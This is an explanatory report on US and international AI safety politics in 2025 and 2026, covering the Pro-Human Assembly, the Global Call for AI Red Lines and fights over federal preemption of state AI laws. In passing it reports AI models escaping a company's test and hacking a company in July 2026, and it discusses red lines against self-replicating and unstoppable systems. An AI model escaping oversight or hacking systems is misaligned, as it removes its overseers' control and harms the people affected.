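On September 15, 2026, the institute brought the alliance to Washington for a day-long Pro-Human Assembly. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears, and the actor Ashley Judd.

Sanders told the audience that someone racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes. He wanted President Trump to use his meeting with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon, who spoke after him, also attacked the technology industry's "oligarchs." But he wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). He thought Congress would take too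 long and preferred executive action. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's proposals as "far apart."

A government could try to combine the two, for instance by withholding chips until China accepts inspections. That would be hard if the quarantine covered all contact, because scientists and officials from both countries would have to work out what inspectors should count. Sanders would also start negotiating immediately, while Bannon would make no concessions to Beijing.

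Both men's remedies also depended on Trump, since only a president can issue an executive order or negotiate a treaty. Two days before the assembly, Trump had dismissed the latest warnings and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies, not Congress, should police safety. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026), the House was due to vote that week on AI legislation, but it dealt with data centers' effect on electricity bills.

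The assembly put pressure on politicians, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. But AI company leaders had called for a slowdown days earlier, so it is hard to know what the assembly added. Sanders had also taken a risk with his supporters by proposing a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he was siding with "doomers," whose warnings some people see as another form of industry hype.

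### The coalition that followed

Turning signatures on a declaration into a campaign takes staff and money. The Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in February, with a budget of up to $8 million for Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute is a charity, so it can't endorse candidates, while the AI industry's super PACs can support or oppose them directly.

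On the day of the assembly, more than 50 organizations announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition. According to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), the coalition's members come from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building, and include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and AI Safety Asia.

The new coalition's steering committee includes no unions or religious bodies, the kinds of groups that made the declaration newsworthy. According to Pro-Human AI Coalition, the committee's five members are the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute, which had reservations about liability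 and competition.

The coalition has five programs. One coordinates policy work at state, federal and international level, and another develops campaign messages. Two aim to change the market by designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair" and encouraging demand for them. The fifth seeks cooperation among "middle powers," meaning countries other than the United States and China. The market programs are more hopeful than a ban and give technology investors a reason to take part. But "open" systems could revive the dispute over open-weight models, and better AI systems don't stop another company from building superintelligence.

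### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most ambitious international statement was the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on September 22, 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organized it.

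More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organizations supported the call at its launch. They included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Unlike the New Orleans meeting, the call welcomed people who work at AI companies, because its organizers needed scientific and diplomatic authority more than support from American voters.

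The call asks governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of prohibitions to governments, so people with different fears can sign it. The organizers suggest examples, most of which have some counterpart in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Suggested red line | Closest principle in the declaration | How inspectors could check |
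|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear weapons | No AI control of weapons of mass destruction | Very hard, since command systems are secret |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | General principle of human control | Hard, since a software update can remove the human |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Liberty and data rights | Easier where courts and journalists are free |
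| AI that poses as a human | Labels and honest identity | Test public products |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | None | Test models with secret government knowledge |
| Malicious cyberattacks | None | Test models, though defenders want similar skills |
| Systems that copy or improve themselves without approval | No self-replication or autonomous self-improvement | Hard inside a company, before release |
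| Systems that people can't shut down | Off-switch | Test the developer's controls, if it grants access |

Some of these lines, such as those on surveillance and social scoring, restrict what people do with AI, and a country can cross them with fairly ordinary technology. Others concern what a system does by itself, so a developer could cross them by accident. An agreement would have to specify whether a model crosses a line when it first shows an ability in a test, or only when someone releases it. An agreement that covered only released products would miss an escape during a company's own tests, like the one in July 2026.

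Supporters of red lines argue that governments don't have to agree on AI policy as a whole. China and the United States could both forbid self-replicating systems while disagreeing about free speech and chips. A few prohibitions are also easier for the public to understand than a licensing system. But the easiest lines to agree on may be ones nobody wants to cross. Companies have a strong commercial reason to let AI improve AI, and armies have a military reason to want autonomous weapons. An agreement to prohibit those two would reduce the danger more than an agreement to prohibit social scoring, but would be much harder to get.

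### Why governments will miss the deadline

The end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without such an agreement. The call gave governments about 15 months to negotiate binding rules and put them into effect. For comparison, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, spent about two years negotiating an AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. That treaty largely exempts national security, and its members only have to assess whether they need to ban particular uses.

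The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejected the idea within days. On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed centralized international control of AI. China has been more willing to discuss global rules and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Hosting the organization would also give China more influence over the rules.

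In August 2025, a month before the call, the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel may summarize evidence but not prescribe policy, so it could report that self-replicating AI is dangerous but could not propose a ban. Its mandate also excludes military AI, and therefore at least two of the suggested red lines. The General Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, so the second comes after the call's deadline.

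The international AI summits have moved away from prohibitions. Britain held the first in 2023 to discuss the most serious risks. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi, called the AI Impact Summit, gave more attention to development and wider access. Its final declaration relied on voluntary cooperation.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing red lines into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited practices such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. These rules show that lawmakers in a large market can adopt red lines without a global agreement, but they don't forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

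The call can still be useful after a missed deadline. Diplomats can use its list of red lines in later negotiations, and a serious accident could leave governments looking for a text in a hurry. The organizers will have to decide whether to set a new date. Officials may take a second date less seriously than the first, especially if the new text is no more specific about who should agree to what.

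### Priorities outside the United States and Europe

For many groups elsewhere, the first concern is that a few rich countries get AI's benefits and make the decisions about it. At a panel of Chinese and American scientists convened by Sanders, a speaker named Xue rejected the idea of a US–China race, Broadband Breakfast reports. Xue was more concerned about an "AI divide" in which most people never get to use AI. People in a country that has hardly begun to use AI can see a campaign to slow it down very differently.

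People in poorer countries also do some of the work behind AI models. In 2023, moderators in Nairobi who had worked for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted to form a union. Many had spent their days looking at violent or sexual material for low pay. A red line against self-replication would not help them, and the rules on pay and psychological care that would help them do not address loss of control. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, works on language technology for African languages, which large companies have long neglected. Its members need data and computing power, and safety rules could make both harder to get.

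Governments outside the great powers have often led on arms control. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later set 2026 as the target for one. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed these weapons since 2014, in a forum where a single country can block a decision. For people living near an armed conflict, a machine that selects human targets may be a more pressing danger than superintelligence.

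People from many countries have signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including more than a dozen professors and students at one Brazilian university. Yet its poll and advertising campaign were aimed at American voters, and its principles do not mention poorer countries' access to AI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's program for middle powers could correct this if those countries help write the proposals. They will probably want something in return for accepting limits, such as access to safe models, public computing centers or a share in running the inspections. Safety advocates would have to persuade the United States and China to help pay for this.

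## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Most of the binding rules that AI safety advocates have won are American state laws, and Congress could override all of them with a single federal law. Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have been trying to get such a law passed since May 2025 but have not succeeded. In June 2026, two House members from opposite parties offered audits of frontier developers and money for federal testing in exchange for preemption. Most of the alliance that had defeated the earlier attempts also rejected this offer.

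### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the first version of the moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years (quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*), without putting federal rules in their place. Republicans hoped that including it in a budget package would let them enact it without any Democratic votes.

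Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving federal money to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which limits nonbudget provisions in budget reconciliation bills. According to Inside Privacy, a state would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to stay eligible for additional grants from a federal broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

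The new fund held $500 million, or about $10 million per state, which California could easily have refused to keep its AI laws. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put the program's original $42 billion at risk. An average state's share of that would be $840 million, which few governors could have turned down.

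By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states had come out against the moratorium. Unions, religious groups, artists and child-safety groups opposed it too. Cantwell's office noted that the opposition ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Many of these opponents had reasons that had little to do with AI. Governors and attorneys general rarely welcome a law that takes away their powers, and the National Conference of State Legislatures complained of federal overreach and a threat to infrastructure investment, as well as the danger to children's privacy.

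### A compromise that lasted a day

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee held a public discussion with Cantwell on June 18 about the harm the moratorium would do to consumers. But by June 29, she had agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, including ones on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses.

The exemptions covered only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Nearly any law that restrains a chatbot burdens its developer in some way, so companies could have challenged even the exempted laws in court. Child-safety groups and artists had little reason to trust the exemptions, and Blackburn dropped the deal the next day. She then joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether.

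The Senate passed their amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on the budget package. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The Senate then passed the rest of the package 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

### What the vote showed

The agreement was much narrower than the 99 votes make it look. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision, which he had defended for weeks. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed only four Republicans to win, and Blackburn and Collins had already joined them. Once two more seemed likely to follow, the remaining Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for a losing provision that many Republican governors opposed. Their leaders also needed almost every Republican vote for the package and could not risk a fight over AI.

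Some opponents of the ban still wanted federal AI rules. Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work on a national framework, and Blackburn wanted federal rules that would eventually override state ones. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy. The vote is good evidence that senators disliked a ban that offered nothing in return, but little evidence of what they would accept in exchange for one.

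AI safety advocates mainly contributed organizing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran a petition with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen that gathered 25,000 responses in its first two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* reports that the count later passed 60,000. That is about one American adult in 4,400, which is unlikely to put much pressure on senators. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, defended transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. His statement with the petition did not mention catastrophic risk.

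The moratorium would probably have failed without the safety groups. The senators who mattered most were Republicans, and 17 Republican governors, the music industry and parents had more influence on them than a petition did. Safety advocates may have gained more from the moratorium's defeat than they contributed to it, since it left states free to enact SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December.

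### From Congress to the executive branch

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November 2025. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. That bill normally needs support from both parties, so opponents had more ways to stop the preemption language than they had in the budget fight. The attempt failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

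President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also used broadband money as leverage, as Cruz had, by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for program funds that don't go toward building networks. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

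Butler's legal point may well be right, but the administration can discourage state laws without winning a case. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable." Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

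In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law. The old act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, while the new one is based on notifying consumers. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the old act in court, but no court had ruled before the state replaced it. Their lawsuits probably added to the pressure for a change, though Colorado's governor and legislators had been trying to soften the act since 2024. AI ethics advocates lost more from the replacement than AI safety advocates did, because the old act did not address catastrophic risk.

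In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House also asked Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard," which EPIC dismissed as offering little protection. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement with a more ambitious legal theory, under which federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

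### An offer of audits in exchange for preemption

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. It was the first proposal to offer AI safety advocates a real trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms.

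Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Federally licensed outside organizations would have checked their compliance twice a year. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

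The auditors would also have judged whether a company's plan was good enough, which would have closed the largest gap in SB 53. The draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, into law and authorized $100 million a year for it. The center's budget at the time was $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

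In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still have regulated how people and companies use AI, and they would have kept their general laws on civil rights, consumer privacy, product liability and labor. Trahan's office expected California to lose a law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

The office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that all three laws could be preempted. The draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, which Trahan saw as a safeguard because the administration might not enforce them. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the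 bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The safeguard would therefore have been weakest when the federal government wanted to protect a company.

The preemption was temporary, but the testing center's authority, which was part of what states would get in exchange, would also have ended after three years. Congress would have had to negotiate again to keep the audits running.

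### Who turned it down

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the same day, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter."

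Safety groups disagreed about the draft's merits but agreed in opposing its preemption of state laws. Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and supported the outside audits, but did not think these provisions justified taking power from the states. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

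On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort in collaboration with ARI, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Safety advocates had previously been one small group among many, but in this fight they helped recruit the others.

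The industry also had objections. NetChoice, a trade group, supported the effort in general but feared that aggressive audits would expose trade secrets. The draft's supporters were lukewarm and its opponents were determined, so it would have difficulty getting 60 votes in the Senate.

### The advertisements against Trahan

ARI announced a campaign in Trahan's district on the Monday before the text was released, as MacKenzie describes in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. Trahan had already said she was working on a preemption bill, and in May ARI had started a petition against it with Encode, Public Citizen and others.

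*Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a critical opinion column, puts the cost in six figures and describes two ads. One shows footage of 1960s civil rights marches, then claims that "AI oligarchs" want to roll back those rights and that Trahan is on their side. The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a boy's suicide and a school shooting, both involving chatbots, and then asks viewers to call Trahan.

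Both ads were misleading about the draft that appeared that week. It kept state civil rights laws and most rules on products that companies have already released, as Carson acknowledged in a Boston Globe op-ed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's better argument was about how courts would apply the wording. Its *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* warns that technology companies would use the broad clause against laws the sponsors did not intend to affect.

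That could have happened, because it is hard to say where developing a model ends and releasing it begins. For example, a company could have argued that California's later proposal to curb flattery by children's chatbots regulated how developers train models. An ad about this possibility would have been accurate but much less interesting.

Keller wondered what ARI hoped to gain by running ads against an ally. Trahan had called the 2025 moratorium "morally bankrupt" and faced only token opposition for reelection, so the ads were very unlikely to unseat her. They made more sense as a warning to other Democrats who might trade away state laws.

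### An alliance that could block but not bargain

In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks the warning may have worked too well. Leicht liked the draft and noticed that the ads ignored what it offered on safety. In Leicht's account, advocates expected the terms to improve with time, so they wanted to defeat early deals quickly. To beat the 2025 moratorium, they had also joined an alliance so broad that it could agree on little except opposition. Most of its child-safety groups, unions and populists would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk alone.

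The record of that June largely supports the second claim. An audit of frontier models every six months matters a great deal to someone who fears loss of control, but hardly at all to a flight attendant. The unions' statement did not ask for stronger audits, and offering them would not have won the unions' support. To accept the draft, ARI would have had to break with partners it had just asked to help protect state laws.

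Leicht admits that the draft almost certainly would never have passed. Leicht thinks the greater harm is to later bills, because a politician who takes catastrophic risk seriously but disagrees with unions or privacy groups might conclude that proposing a compromise leads to attack ads. Nobody can count the legislators who stayed silent for this reason, but Trahan and Obernolte returned with a new bill within two months.

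### The case for refusing

Refusal made more sense because states were still passing laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The federal draft would have allowed 15 days for most incidents. Fines under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation.

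The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 just before the federal draft appeared, and the governor signed it in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Safety advocates could therefore expect some outside audits without giving up anything, although these would start later than the federal ones and happen half as often.

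Advocates also feared that preemption would keep states from responding as the technology changed. Three years before the draft, the strongest public model was GPT-4, and a legislature writing rules for it would have had little reason to consider AI agents that hack into companies. If Congress failed to update the federal rules, states could not have filled the gap until the preemption expired.

The other argument was that a better offer would come. Democrats had a good chance of winning the House in November 2026, and they did. Axios reported before the election that if they won, they could write a tougher framework of their own with fewer concessions on preemption.

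However, people who argue for waiting tend to overlook its drawbacks. No state can give federal testers $100 million a year or the classified information they need to test AI for weapons risks. A Democratic House would also still need a Senate supermajority and the support of a president who has been trying to remove state laws altogether. Waiting could therefore lead to better proposed terms but make them less likely to be enacted.

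### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt only new state duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and laws of general application. The bill would also create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that it would give the government a way to halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

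| Proposal | State laws it would stop | For how long | What it offered on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget package, May 2025 | Nearly all laws that regulate AI | Ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn's deal, June 2025 | The same, with some exemptions, in states that took broadband money | Five years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models | Three years | Audits twice a year, money for federal testing |
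| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | No end date | Audits, power to halt deployment |

Some members of the alliance began to bargain. Encode, which had supported the May petition against Trahan's plan, called the new bill "very much a step in the right direction." The Alliance for a Better Future, which represents conservative family groups, praised its targeted approach. Leicht thought it "actually worth going for," and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere. These quotations come from *What They're Saying*, a selection of praise published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that includes no unions.

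ARI welcomed the changes but wanted further ones. Preemption would start at once, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight might take years to establish. The new bill, unlike the June draft, set no end date for preemption, and it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Another group in Trahan's release, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The sponsors could meet that request by changing a clause, without giving up preemption.

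The alliance as a whole still found it much easier to block a law than to negotiate one, but its refusal in June did not stop individual members from negotiating in July. The refusal may have helped them, since the sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of complaints. Also in July, AI models escaped a test and hacked a company, which made a strong federal law easier to defend.

On November 19, after the election, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption" in a summary of a revised bill. This would let a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one does. The proposal comes close to the "floor, not a ceiling" that unions and safety groups had requested in April. It also removes much of the industry's reason to support the bill, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

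### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. The president's order is still in place, but according to Broadband Breakfast, neither the task force's lawsuits nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling by late November. SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1. Democrats take control of the House the same month, and Trahan's revised bill is the leading proposal.

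Under her floor, someone would still have to decide which law protects people more. If the bill kept the June draft's deadlines, New York's 72-hour rule would be stricter for most incidents but weaker for imminent dangers, which developers would have to report to federal officials within 24 hours. A judge who compared the laws clause by clause could keep the stricter parts of each, but one who compared them as a whole might strike down New York's law.

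## Keeping AI safety from becoming a one-party cause

President Trump can veto any version of Trahan's bill until January 2029, and Democrats can't override a veto without Republican votes. AI safety advocates therefore need allies in both parties. They have some now. Climate advocates also had allies in both parties in the 1990s, but they lost the support of much of the Republican Party within about a decade.

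### How climate change became partisan

In 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the figures were 41% and 76%, according to Dunlap's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*. Average concern rose slightly over the decade, so the split wasn't visible in the national trend.

Democrats and Republicans had already begun to move apart on the environment in general. The Society Pages (2014) describes research in which Democrats were always more likely than Republicans to want the government to spend more on environmental protection. The gap held steady from 1974 to 1990 and then grew substantially. The researchers connect the change to conservative foundations and think tanks that began to dispute how serious environmental problems were. Fossil fuel companies such as Exxon paid for some of that work.

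Voters also took cues from politicians and commentators about what their own side thought. In 1997, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. According to Gallup, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh criticized both the evidence for global warming and the proposals to limit it. They especially attacked Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, and their criticism seems to have helped make Republican leaders skeptical. Lopsided votes in Congress do little to prevent an issue from becoming partisan. A few months before Kyoto, the Senate had agreed 95 to 0 that the United States should not join a treaty that exempted developing countries, a margin similar to the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws.

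Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party increasingly predicted concern about the environment, above all about global warming. People divided along party lines only as they learned about the subject and their leaders' positions on it.

Leaders can also narrow a partisan gap. Axios (2018) reports that Republican belief in climate change peaked in 2008, when the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, wanted to limit emissions, and then dropped 14% by 2010. The timing fits the theory, although a recession and a Democratic climate bill in those years could also have changed Republicans' minds.

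Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, misinformation made people see vaccines as more harmful, and this effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Corrections worked only when they came from a source in the reader's own party. The paper concludes that the party gap on vaccines comes mostly from years of messages from leaders, not from differences in how each side processes information.

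If public opinion on AI follows the same pattern as opinion on climate change and vaccines, publicity is risky for AI safety advocates. A campaign that teaches millions of people about AI could widen the gap between the parties' views on it unless leaders of both take the danger seriously.

### Where voters stand on AI

Republicans and Democrats held similar views on AI in 2025, as they had on global warming in 1997. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. But Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021. If both trends continued, the parties would soon diverge.

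Opinions about who should control AI seem to depend on who is president. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The parties had also moved from practically tied to 12 points apart in their distrust of AI companies.

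Republicans now think better of most of these companies than Democrats do. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the pollster John Gerzema as saying that every major AI company except Anthropic had shifted to the right. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products earlier that year. If voters come to associate AI safety with Anthropic, the company's dispute with the president could lead them to take sides on AI safety by party.

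But many Republicans have not adopted Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with 42% unsure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The party gap was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points. Both parties also support some specific safeguards. In an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, majorities of each wanted the government to review the most advanced models before release.

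| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Supports review of advanced models before release (Fort Worth Star-Telegram) | 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
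| Approves of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The pollsters used different samples and wording, so small differences between the partisan gaps mean little. Still, the parties are closest on whether AI is worrying and furthest apart when a question mentions Trump. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in 2022 and 2023, when Democratic and Republican local officials disagreed less about AI's effects than about how to respond to them.

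Neither party clearly has the advantage with voters on AI yet. In late September 2026, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in another poll.

Competition with China could divide the parties even if both fear AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

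### What could turn AI partisan

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it becomes part of. The paper draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part in the survey, so the case studies are the stronger evidence.

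Early AI bills often won support from both parties because their backers could choose a less partisan area of policy. A rule about algorithms in insurance, for example, doesn't have to become a dispute about policing or race. Bipartisan support became harder to win as AI got tied to subjects already associated with one party, as lobbyists organized, and as legislators moved from study groups to stricter rules.

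A coalition's partners influence all four. If AI safety advocates work mainly with unions and environmental groups, legislators may treat a testing bill as part of the Democratic program. Worry about jobs already differs by party. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Religious groups and China hawks can make the same bill look conservative. A mixed coalition gives voters less of a partisan cue, provided that both kinds of partners speak up about the same bill.

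Republicans and Democrats in Congress already differ on data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Newsweek's ratings of every member on a scale from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The results were more mixed on AI as a whole.

Disagreement inside each party has slowed this sorting. On the right, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) attacks Republican leaders for trying to "jam" preemption into must-pass bills and describes David Sacks as a billionaire AI investor. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won a primary while attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Republican voters who hear Steve Bannon share a program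 with Bernie Sanders get a different cue from the one Trump gives them. Among Democrats, progressives who want a pause disagree with colleagues such as Ritchie Torres of New York, the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that promote the industry.

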